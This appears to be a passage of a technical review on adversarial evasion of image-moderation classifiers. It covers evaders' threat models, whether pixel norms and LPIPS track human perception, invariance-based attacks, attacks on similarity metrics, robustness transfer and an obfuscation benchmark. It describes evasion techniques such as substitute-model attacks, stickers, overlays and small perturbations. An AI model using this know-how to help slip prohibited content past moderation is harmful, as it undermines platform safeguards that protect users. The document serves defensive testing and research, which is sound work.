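Someone whose post disappears usually can't tell which moderation layer flagged it, and the same picture may get different responses at different times. This makes it hard to refine a small change by trial and error, but it doesn't stop attacks built on a substitute model.

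If the earlier layers work, most violations that reach the content classifier will be small in scale and come from real people, who are probably more likely to use the editing tools on their phones than attack software. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) argues more broadly that other design choices may reduce the risk enough that a company can avoid the cost and lost accuracy of a robust model.

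### Who sees the altered picture

The best argument for limiting a test to less visible changes is that some of the people who see a picture after the classifier has passed it can still make the attack fail.

A platform's reviewer normally sees only the altered picture and has to decide whether it shows a teapot. A teapot photograph with faint noise still shows one, so subtlety gains the uploader nothing once the picture is under review. It can help earlier, if obvious edits lead the platform to send pictures to a reviewer. Yuan and colleagues recommend that sites add a detector for altered pictures. This would give uploaders a reason to make their altered pictures look unmodified, though the pictures would first have to get past a program rather than a person.

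Other users can report a picture, but they usually don't have the original to compare it with. Someone who objects to the content will report it whether or not the edit is visible, and someone who was looking for that content has no reason to report either version. A less visible edit helps only when the edit itself would draw attention to a picture that people would otherwise scroll past, and even then the picture only has to avoid looking suspicious.

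Uploaders have a stronger need to hide their changes when they want to deceive the viewer. A shopper may distrust an advertisement with a mangled product photograph, so a dishonest seller needs one that doesn't look suspicious. A harasser who wants people to believe a compromising picture, or someone spreading a false news image, needs the image to look unmodified. These viewers usually don't have the original for comparison, although a famous news photograph would be an exception.

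In practice, phishers meet such a requirement only loosely. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) examined hundreds of phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector and found most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised other pages as fake. Victims know roughly what the real company's page looks like but can't compare it closely with the fake, so the fake only has to avoid suspicion. Many phishers evidently accept that a lot of visitors will recognise their pages as fake.

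Uploaders who want to keep their accounts may need to be able to deny that they were evading moderation. Whoever handles the appeal probably has only the picture as posted. A sticker placed exactly over the part that the classifier detects is evidence of intent, and the uploader could lose the account over it. If the picture looks unmodified, the uploader can claim an honest mistake. The content is still prohibited, so deniability only helps the uploader avoid the extra penalty for evasion.

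### The ad-blocking case

Going unnoticed matters most directly in ad-blocking. Tramèr and colleagues attacked visual ad-blockers, where the human observer is a website visitor who has installed software to avoid advertisements and can leave if the page looks broken.

A sticker across the advertisement might defeat the ad-blocker, but it would spoil the ad that the advertiser paid for. Heavy noise over the whole page would drive visitors away. The publisher therefore needs the altered page to look normal to keep its advertisers and visitors, not because it fears being caught.

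Visitors never see the original advertisement, so the altered one only has to be "not suspicious", and the advertising network can even give it new colours and a new layout. The requirement is stricter when an ad-blocker looks for the standard symbol that marks online advertisements, because many visitors know the symbol and a changed version has to look unmodified to them.

The advertising case applies poorly to moderation because part of the audience for a prohibited picture often wants to see it, while visitors don't want to see the advertisement.

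### What the record leaves out

People can report only the attacks they notice. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied messages that got past every security filter at five companies over ten months. Each message was in the sample because its recipient had spotted it, so a message that fooled all its recipients would be missing. Surveys have the same problem. *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) found evidence in the answers of 139 industry practitioners that people do evade AI systems, but practitioners can't describe an evasion that nobody at their company detected.

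Selection of this kind weakens any claim that subtle attacks are rare, but not the finding that visible ones work. Yuan and colleagues found thousands of plainly altered pictures on sites that ban them, so evaders don't always need their changes to go unnoticed. Their study is also the least affected by selection, because it sampled posts directly instead of relying on reports. However, the sample didn't include pictures that the platforms blocked at upload, so it can't show which alterations people tried without success.

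The evidence is also getting old. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still relied on earlier work by Apruzzese and others to say that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. Yuan and colleagues' pictures date from 2018, when computing a small change took expertise that AI agents can now supply. Uploaders may use such changes more often today, even though their need for them hasn't grown.

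### Limits for different settings

The table gives the loosest limit that still meets each kind of evader's needs. "Observed" means field studies recorded evaders working this way, and "inferred" means the entry follows from what the observer wants.

| Setting | Human observer | Has the original? | Limit on the change | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam for prohibited products | Possible customers | No | Content survives; visible edits allowed | Observed by Yuan and colleagues, mainly in China in 2018 |
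| Prohibited pictures for a willing audience | People who want to see them | No | Content survives; visible edits allowed | Inferred from the spam study |
| Pages that imitate a company | The intended victim | No, but knows the company | Not suspicious, often loosely met | Observed by Apruzzese and colleagues, Ji and colleagues and Draganovic and colleagues, in phishing only |
| Dishonest advertisements on a platform | Shoppers | No | Not suspicious | Inferred from phishing |
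| Harassment with a picture of a particular person | The target and people who know them | Rarely | Person stays recognisable; looks unmodified if viewers must believe it | Inferred |
| False news images | Readers | Sometimes | Looks unmodified | Inferred |
| Uploader protecting a valued account | Staff who handle appeals | Rarely | Looks unmodified | Inferred |
| Site that screens for visible tampering | A reviewer, after a program | No | Looks unmodified to the program | Inferred |
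| Advertisements facing an ad-blocker | Visitors to the page | No | Not suspicious; a known symbol must look unmodified | Need inferred; attack shown in tests |
| Any upload that a person compares with its source | Whoever makes the comparison | Yes | Identical to the original | Inferred; no case in these field studies |

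## Whether pixel norms and learned metrics match what people see

Some evaders need viewers to believe that an altered picture is unmodified, or even that it is the original. Testing a classifier against them requires a formula that predicts what people notice. The usual choices are pixel norms and learned distances such as LPIPS.

A tester who relies on such a formula makes two separate assumptions, which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, call necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the budget is ε:

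- A small distance is *necessary* for similarity if every picture that looks like the original is within ε of it.
- A small distance is *sufficient* for similarity if every picture within ε of the original looks like it.

If two images can look the same to people without being a small distance apart, the test leaves out changes that nobody would notice, and the classifier may seem more robust than it is. If images a small distance apart can look different, the attack can produce pictures that have plainly changed and may no longer show the prohibited content. The tester would wrongly count pictures without that content as evasions, and adversarial training on them would teach the classifier wrong labels.

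### Moving a striped picture by one pixel

Suppose black and white vertical stripes, each eight pixels wide, fill a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and someone moves the pattern one pixel to the right. One column in every eight switches between black and white. That is 28 columns, so 28 × 224 × 3 = 18,816 values change by the full 255 levels. Yet the two pictures look the same side by side.

The table compares the moved stripes with two other alterations of the same picture.

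| Altered picture | Values changed | 2-norm | Infinity norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes moved by one pixel | 18,816 | 137 | 1 |
| Plain mid-grey rectangle | 150,528 | 194 | 0.5 |
| Every value changed by 4 levels | 150,528 | 6.1 | 0.016 |

The infinity norm puts a blank grey rectangle closer to the original than the moved stripes. A budget large enough to include the moved stripes would include every possible picture. The 2-norm does a little better, but only because the stripes are wide. If they were one pixel wide, the move would swap black and white everywhere and produce a 2-norm of 388, twice that of the grey rectangle.

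Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (*E-LPIPS*, 2019) call the one-pixel shift a classic example of this weakness, and say that small rotations, slight blur and changes in brightness cause similar trouble. This weakness also affects ordinary photographs. Sharif and colleagues reproduce small pictures of a dog and a horse that other researchers had shifted and rotated until a network labelled them a cat and a truck. People still easily see the dog and the horse, but in each picture at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the infinity norm of the change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

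A small norm is therefore not necessary for similarity, and anyone can shift or rotate a picture on a phone.

### Small changes that mislead people

Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency with 399 people in the United States. They showed the original and altered versions of a picture to different groups and asked each group what the picture showed. They didn't ask people to rate similarity because pictures can be similar in many ways. If the groups give different answers, the two versions can't be perceptually similar, but if they agree, the versions probably are.

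Each participant was in one of three groups and labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten options for each. The first group saw unaltered pictures. The second saw pictures altered to fool a neural network but not people. The third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but to fool both people and the network.

The researchers ran a separate study for each of three norms. For the 0-norm, they used handwritten digits from MNIST. A standard attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average for the second group, and a team member changed 4.5% by hand for the third group. For the other two norms, they used CIFAR-10 photographs and a program to make both sets of changes. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label for the original picture.

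| Norm | Size of change | Participants | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0-norm | Under 5% of pixels on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Infinity norm | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 0-norm result is the clearest. People in the third group chose the original label only 3% of the time and were nearly as confident as those who saw unaltered digits (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so they evidently saw a different digit. In the other two studies, the third group's confidence fell to about 3, so many of those pictures may have been hard to make out rather than clearly showing something else.

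The budgets for the photographs were also unusually large. An infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25 pixel levels, three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The 2-norm budget of 6 is about three and a half times the largest 2-norm that an 8/255 infinity-norm budget allows for pictures of this size. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets may make it impossible to mislead people. Their results show that a norm alone doesn't guarantee similarity, but not that a picture can lose its content within 4/255.

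### Classifiers that keep the old label

If an altered picture has a new correct label, a classifier that still gives it the old one is wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, searched for such pictures inside the norm ball. If f is the classifier and g gives the correct label, their attack looks for an altered picture x′ such that

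$$f(x') = f(x), \quad g(x') \ne g(x), \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture altered so that its correct label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. This is the reverse of an ordinary evasion attack, which changes the classifier's answer but not the correct label.

Robustness to small pixel changes can make a classifier miss changes that people see. For example, a simple digit classifier can first set every pixel darker than mid-grey to black and every other pixel to white. This removes most small changes, so the classifier resists infinity-norm attacks well. But someone can turn a white 1 on a black background into a 4 by adding strokes slightly darker than mid-grey. A person sees a 4, while the classifier turns the new strokes black and still labels the image a 1.

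Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the idea on a larger scale. For each MNIST image, their program searched the training data for a similar-looking image of a different digit, which it could rotate, shift or resize to improve the match. It then changed the first image towards the second, either within an infinity-norm bound or by altering as few pixels as possible. They also altered 50 images by hand.

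Forty people labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| 0-norm, by program (about 26 of 784 pixels) | 55% |
| Infinity norm 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Infinity norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Infinity norm 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Infinity norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% is probably a little high. Tramèr and colleagues report that people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 digits and didn't agree on 18. That leaves 48 successes, which is also the number in the text of the 2019 paper.

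The defended classifiers did worse on these pictures than an undefended one. On the successful 0-norm examples, a network with no defence matched people's new labels 80% of the time, while one designed to resist 0-norm attacks matched them 38% of the time. Another classifier had a proof of at least 87% accuracy for infinity-norm changes up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand within that limit. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that every picture within the limit keeps its original label.

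These budgets are very large for photographs, since 0.4 is 102 levels out of 255. Smaller changes can still matter. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, and the change had the same 2-norm as random noise that people could barely see.

A 2-norm budget that allows mild noise across a photograph can also allow someone to remove a small object. Suppose a teapot fills a 20-by-20-pixel area in the background of a 224-by-224 photograph, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. Painting it out might change the area's 1,200 color values by about 0.4 each, which gives a 2-norm of 0.4 × √1,200, or about 14. Mild noise that changes every value in the photograph by 10/255 gives about 15.

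The same budget lets an uploader add a small teapot to a harmless photograph. The new picture breaks the rule, but a classifier trained to give the same answer for every image within that budget of the original would pass it, so the picture would be a valid evasion. Adversarial training with too large a budget can therefore help an evader.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a distance and one labelled example from each category, a program could classify any picture correctly by finding the nearest example. The proof applies to learned distances as well as pixel norms, but it concerns what a picture shows, and predicting whether people will notice a change might be easier.

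### One test for every p-norm

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, directly studied whether people notice changes to an image. They point out that people can see a change long before it makes them name a different object, and that Sharif and colleagues had tested only three norms.

The researchers used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. For each, they chose ten directions of change, meaning patterns of pixel values to alter. Two came from standard attacks on a network, and the researchers designed the other eight. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when they first noticed it, a point called the just-noticeable difference. They could go back to check the original.

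Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the results of 42. They excluded everyone who failed any of four trials in which an obvious change appeared at a known step.

If people's eyes worked like a p-norm, each photograph would have a fixed threshold r, and people would notice a change once its p-norm reached r. Nobody knows p or r, but the researchers found a way to test the idea without them:

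1. Choose s values in the photograph and change each by the same amount, a. Raise the dark values and lower the bright ones, so that none goes outside the permitted range.
2. The p-norm of this change is the p-th root of s copies of aᵖ added together, or a × s^(1/p).
3. Choose another set of s values somewhere else in the photograph. Its p-norm follows the same formula.
4. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts at which people first notice each change. If both changes have reached the same threshold r, then

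$$a_1 s^{1/p} = r = a_2 s^{1/p}, \quad \text{so} \quad a_1 = a_2$$

The values of p and r drop out. If people notice the two changes at different amounts, no p-norm describes what they see.

Both patterns changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, one at random positions and the other around the cat's eyes. Half the participants had noticed the change around the eyes by the time it reached 37 levels, but the scattered change had to reach 62 levels before half noticed it. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments if people were equally sensitive to both patterns. Sen and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold than usual because they ran nine tests, and this result easily met it.

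The formula doesn't cover the 0-norm, which counts only how many values changed. Sen and colleagues rejected that norm separately, because the number of values that had to change before people noticed varied widely with the strength of each change.

In the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 levels. They noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, even though it altered almost nine times as many values. No p-norm fits this result, because changing more values by the same amount can't make the distance smaller. The researchers suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

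The study used only three photographs, so it can't show how poorly norms match what people see on average, but one clear exception is enough to disprove a claim about all pictures. The participants also watched each change grow from the original, so they were probably better at spotting changes than most people, who see only the uploaded picture.

Sen and colleagues used the same responses to test three other measures. A measure that matches human vision should give every just-noticeable change to a photograph about the same distance. None did:

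- **Earth mover's distance** is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of pixel values into the other's. It was far larger for a barely noticeable change to the whole cat photograph than for one to a small rectangle in the middle.
- **SSIM** gave different distances for a change to the whole panda photograph and a change computed by an attack.
- **The last hidden layer of a network** had a median distance of 1.8 for scattered red dots on the macaw and 13.6 for changes made by PGD. PGD had attacked that same network, so a large response there is hardly surprising.

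Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can also be high for pictures of different people. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig gave an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise to the original gave 0.87. A tester who used SSIM to model harassment could therefore accept a picture of the wrong person.

The 3-norm fitted the responses best of all the measures, meaning its values varied least between just-noticeable changes. The values still varied a lot, so Sen and colleagues recommend it only as an approximation. Their ranking also depends on how they put the measures on a common scale.

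### Why the correlations disagree

Studies of how well distances predict human judgements have reached very different, though not necessarily contradictory, results. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS, while *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best of 15 measures rarely exceeded a correlation of 0.3.

The main reason is that the first correlation uses averages and the second uses single pictures. Each average from Laidlaw and colleagues combines roughly 133 pairs of pictures, which removes most of the differences between individual pictures.

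An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a distance perfectly captures the average visibility of each attack but knows nothing about why some pictures hide a change better than others. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of visibility between attacks and σ_w the standard deviation between pictures within one attack. The correlations for single pictures and for averages of n pictures are then

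$$r_{\text{single}} = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}}, \qquad r_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/n}}$$

With σ_b = 0.2, σ_w = 0.6 and n = 133, the correlation is 0.32 for single pictures and 0.97 for averages, although both calculations use the same distance and human judgements. Within a single attack the correlation would be zero, because this distance captures only differences between attacks. Fazlija and colleagues calculated their correlations within each attack.

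The studies also gave participants different tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues asked them whether two pictures were the same, while Fazlija and colleagues asked whether a single picture looked real or modified. A photo of a red teapot recoloured blue is far from the original but may look genuine, so a distance could measure the difference accurately and still be bad at predicting whether people think the picture has been modified.

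Much of the evidence for LPIPS comes from a third task. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes BAPPS, a dataset of about 484,000 human judgements. In its main task, people see a small image patch with two distorted versions and choose the one closer to the original. According to Kettunen and colleagues, two versions of LPIPS score 68.7% and 70.1% on this task, compared with 63% for SSIM and the 2-norm. People score only 73.9% because they often disagree with one another. LPIPS closes between half and two-thirds of the gap between the older measures and people, but the task doesn't measure the distance at which people start to notice a change.

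A metric can correlate highly with people's ratings of single pictures if the changes range from invisible to obvious. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks at five strengths to twelve photographs. Eighteen people viewed each of the 360 results beside its original and rated how visible the damage was.

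| Measure | Correlation of ranks with people's ratings |
| --- | --- |
| MAD, a formula based on human vision | 0.973 |
| 2-norm | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| 0-norm | 0.915 |
| Infinity norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that formulas designed to match human vision are a good replacement. But in their own results, only MAD beat the 2-norm by rank correlation among the 15 formulas they tested. Another formula tied with the 2-norm because it is the same measure on a different scale.

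This doesn't contradict Sen and colleagues, because all six attacks add something like noise, so a larger change is usually easier to see. The 2-norm fails when a tester uses it to compare different kinds of change, such as noise and a shifted pattern, or changes to different parts of a picture.

The choice of network and layers also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues combined five layers of AlexNet, while Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of the network they attacked. The poor result for that layer is therefore only weak evidence against LPIPS.

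A blog post from the appliedAI institute describes an experiment that used PGD to attack a VGG classifier, then added the same changes to different photographs, where most of them no longer fooled it. LPIPS based on a VGG network gave clearly higher distances to the successful attacks than to the same changes on other photographs, while LPIPS based on AlexNet gave almost the same distances to both. The measured distance can therefore depend on whether the measuring network is like the attacked one. Using a different network helps, but AlexNet didn't solve the problem for another kind of attack, which moves brightness from pixel to pixel.

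### Attacks on LPIPS itself

The attacks described so far target the classifier, but Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS directly, in two ways that correspond to sufficiency and necessity.

The first attack gradually changed one photograph towards an unrelated one, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The final picture looked completely different from the original and was about 16 times as far from it in the 2-norm as the noisy copy was. Two images can therefore have a small LPIPS distance without looking similar.

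The second attack made changes that were hard to see but raised LPIPS as much as possible. The LPIPS distance between a photograph and its altered copy reached 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs in the collection, so two images can look alike without having a small LPIPS distance.

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as closer to an original, while people's judgment stays the same.

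For moderation tests, the first kind of failure is worse, because an attack with an LPIPS budget might return a picture in which the teapot has disappeared, and the tester would count it as an evasion. However, an attack designed only to fool a classifier does not specifically search for such pictures.

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, measures the distance many times and takes the average. Before each measurement, it applies the same random changes to both pictures, such as shifting, flipping or shrinking them, or swapping their colour channels. It also changes the network in several ways. An attacker then has to find a picture that fools LPIPS under nearly all these conditions.

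E-LPIPS was much more robust, even when the attack took the random changes into account. The first attack moved the picture only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, and the second reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs. E-LPIPS scored 69.2% on the BAPPS task, so it matched people about as well as LPIPS did. But a precise measurement takes at least 300 repetitions, which would slow an attack that measures the distance at every step.

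Random changes of this kind don't reliably protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a learned distance is harder to attack than a classifier because the attacker has to control activations throughout the network, not just change the final output. Their evidence is experimental, so a better attack could still succeed. The evidence for *R-LPIPS* (2023), the adversarially trained version of LPIPS, has the same limitation.

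LipSim, the version of DreamSim whose output can't change by more than its input does, offers a proof instead. If φ(x) is its output for picture x, and the distance d(x, y) is the 2-norm of φ(x) − φ(y), then a change δ to y can alter d only by a limited amount:

$$|d(x,y+\delta)-d(x,y)| \le \|\phi(y+\delta)-\phi(y)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

If δ has a 2-norm of 0.5, for example, the distance can't rise or fall by more than 0.5. This rules out Kettunen and colleagues' second kind of attack for small enough changes.

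The proof doesn't show that the distance separates pictures that look different. A useless network that gives every picture the same list also satisfies the inequality, and it puts all pictures at distance zero. Only comparisons with human judgements can show that a distance separates such pictures. The guarantee also depends on the 2-norm, so it is of little use for changes with a large 2-norm, such as the one-pixel shift of the stripes, whose 2-norm is 137.

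### Newer distances

*A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) introduces EDOKS, which compares the geometry and colours of two pictures and is easier to interpret than a neural network. On BAPPS, it came closer to people's choices than other low-level measures and nearly matched the learned ones. But LPIPS also did well on BAPPS and still failed under direct attack, so a good score on ordinary distortions isn't enough to justify using a measure in a threat model.

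*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) questions whether one number can describe similarity. The researchers collected a million human judgements on 25,000 sets of three pictures, asking people about particular aspects of the pictures. For example, a red teapot is closer to a red kettle in colour but closer to a blue teapot in the kind of object it is. Even the strongest vision-language models often disagreed with people about these aspects, but one that the researchers trained on the judgements did better.

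A distance that focuses on a chosen aspect of a picture could suit moderation better than a general one. For a ban on teapot advertisements, a tester could compare pictures by whether they offer a teapot for sale and ignore the colour of the tablecloth. Such a distance could help select pictures for people to check, but Tramèr and colleagues' proof suggests that it probably could not replace the human checkers.

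## Whether robustness to small changes carries over to visible obfuscation

Pixel norms and learned distances leave out many of the changes uploaders make. A platform could still use these measures to choose a classifier if classifiers that resist small changes also resisted stickers, borders and overlaid patterns. Researchers first studied the easier question of whether hardening a classifier against one kind of small change protects it against another.

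### From one small change to another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained copies of ResNet-50 to recognise 100 ImageNet categories and to resist one kind of attack each, then tested every copy against five kinds. Three attacks limited the 1-norm, 2-norm or infinity norm of the pixel change. A fourth limited changes to the frequency components that JPEG files store, and the fifth, an "elastic" attack, bent the picture slightly.

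Training on strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against those attacks but lowered it against all the others. Training on 2-norm changes worked better overall than training on infinity-norm changes, giving slightly lower accuracy against infinity-norm attacks but higher accuracy against the other four.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, then built a benchmark from six attacks that defenders should not train on. Three are the 1-norm, JPEG and elastic attacks. The others draw fog, snow or a striped texture over the picture, and at the larger sizes anyone can see them. The score for an attack A combines six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆:

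$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of the classifier under test. ATA is the best accuracy the researchers reached by training on attack A. If classifiers trained on fog keep 60% accuracy on average and the tested classifier keeps 30%, its score for fog is 50. Testing several attack sizes matters because a weak attack makes any classifier look robust. One classifier trained on 2-norm changes seemed to resist small elastic attacks well but failed against larger ones.

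The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average score over the six attacks that the classifiers had not seen.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Infinity-norm score | Score on unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Infinity norm, 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| Infinity norm, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Infinity norm, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
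| Infinity norm, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Infinity norm, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| 2-norm, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some robustness carries over, since training at 4 levels tripled the score on unseen attacks. Above 4 levels, the infinity-norm score kept rising for a while as the score on unseen attacks fell. The classifier with the best infinity-norm score came seventh on unseen attacks among the twelve hardened against infinity-norm or 2-norm changes. A team that picked its classifier from an infinity-norm leaderboard could therefore easily miss the one that does best on unseen attacks.

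### Training on several kinds of change at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of attack the platform expects. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) measures the trade-offs of this approach. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker could either change each pixel value by up to 4/255 or rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The classifier in the last row trained on whichever attack was more effective on each picture.

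| Training | Unaltered images | Infinity norm | Rotation and shift | Union accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Infinity norm | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Infinity-norm training raised accuracy against rotation by only three percentage points. Training on both attacks worked far better, but the resulting classifier still fell short of the classifiers trained on one attack each. Its union accuracy was 65.7%, compared with the 71.0% possible for a single classifier that matched both of them. The computing time for such training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

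On MNIST the loss in accuracy was much larger. Three specialists, each trained on one attack (1-norm, 2-norm or infinity-norm), kept between 71.8% and 91.1% accuracy against that attack. The best classifier trained on all three attacks had a union accuracy of 52.4%. Part of the reason is gradient masking, in which a network's loss function becomes flat around a picture, so attacks that follow the slope miss nearby pictures that the network misclassifies. Training on those attacks then stops making the network more robust, while attacks that don't need a slope still succeed.

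Tramèr and Boneh use a simple example to explain why the two kinds of robustness might conflict. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak ones, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, the weak features add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

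An infinity-norm attack that lowers every feature by 0.06 moves the average sum to −300 but barely changes the strong feature. A 1-norm attack with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1 but moves the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore fails against the 1-norm attack, and one that relies on the weak features fails against the infinity-norm attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, the same error as always giving one answer. Real pictures are far more complicated, and the experiments show a milder conflict.

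Union accuracy also measures robustness only to attackers who use one kind of change at a time. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between noise and rotation, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. This matters for moderation because many of the altered pictures that Yuan and colleagues found on Chinese platforms combined several kinds of change.

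### A benchmark built for content filtering

These attacks still have a numerical budget. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, by Florian Stimberg and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, sets no such budget and uses alterations that anyone can see. The researchers, some of whom work on the safety of Google's advertising, modelled the alterations on ones they had seen people use against Google's own image policy classifiers.

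The benchmark has 22 obfuscations. They change colours, distort the picture, place it inside another image, lay something over it, or use machine learning to repaint it in a different style. Many have settings that vary at random from picture to picture. Developers may train on 19 of the obfuscations, and the other three are for testing only:

- a coloured pattern over a grey version of the picture
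- triangular areas of reduced contrast
- the picture placed at an angle inside another photograph, for example on a phone screen.

The pictures come from ImageNet. Its 1,000 categories include over 100 dog breeds, which people struggle to tell apart even in clear photographs. Stimberg and colleagues therefore used 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which cover 207 of the original categories.

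The researchers set the strength of each obfuscation by searching for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one large network. They then looked at 50 sample pictures and weakened the settings if more than two had become unrecognisable. This check is sensible, but the sample is small. If two of the 50 were unrecognisable, which the check allowed, the true share could be as high as about 12% (the upper 95% limit).

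A picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets all three held-out versions right. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the held-out obfuscations and category c has n_c test pictures, the score is

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x\in c}\;\prod_{j=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_j(x))=c\big]$$

The product is 1 when all three answers are right and 0 otherwise, so this is the union accuracy, averaged over categories. Dogs make up more than half of the pictures, so without this averaging, a classifier that recognised only dogs could score almost 53%.

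### How the pretrained models did

Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 pretrained models, none of which had been trained on the obfuscations. (The published abstract gives 33, probably because it leaves out five versions of CLIP.) The table shows the best model from each of five groups.

| Model | Unaltered | Pattern | Triangles | Inside a photograph | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
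| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 22.6% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| Big Transfer (ResNet-152x4) | 97.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 98.8% | 82.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 53.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B8) | 99.1% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 61.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L14) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 55.5% |

The first four models are within about two points of one another on unaltered pictures but more than 50 points apart on obfuscated ones. Testing only on unaltered pictures would miss most of that difference. The order is the same in both columns, though, and across all the models, those with higher accuracy on standard ImageNet also tended to do better on the obfuscations.

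Within a model family, larger models did better. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a bigger collection of labelled photographs, helped the Big Transfer models on every obfuscation. It gave mixed results for ConvNeXt and no significant benefit for a vision transformer that the researchers trained themselves. CLIP, which was not trained on these categories, did best on pictures placed inside a photograph, perhaps because its training data from the web included similar pictures.

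Some of these differences depend on how the researchers built and scored the test. They tuned the obfuscations against the Big Transfer model in the table, which probably lowered that model's score. When they counted every picture equally instead of averaging over categories, CLIP's score dropped from 55.5% to 28.8%, and ConvNeXt drew level with the vision transformer at about 59%.

The best possible score is below 100% because some pictures are unrecognisable. Stimberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling from their two strongest models, without measuring how well people do. At least one of the two models got all three versions right for 80.4% of pictures, so they concluded that scores above 80% are realistic. The best model is therefore about 20 points below what should be possible. The held-out obfuscations are also unusually hard, and almost any other three of the 22 would have given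 most of the models higher scores.

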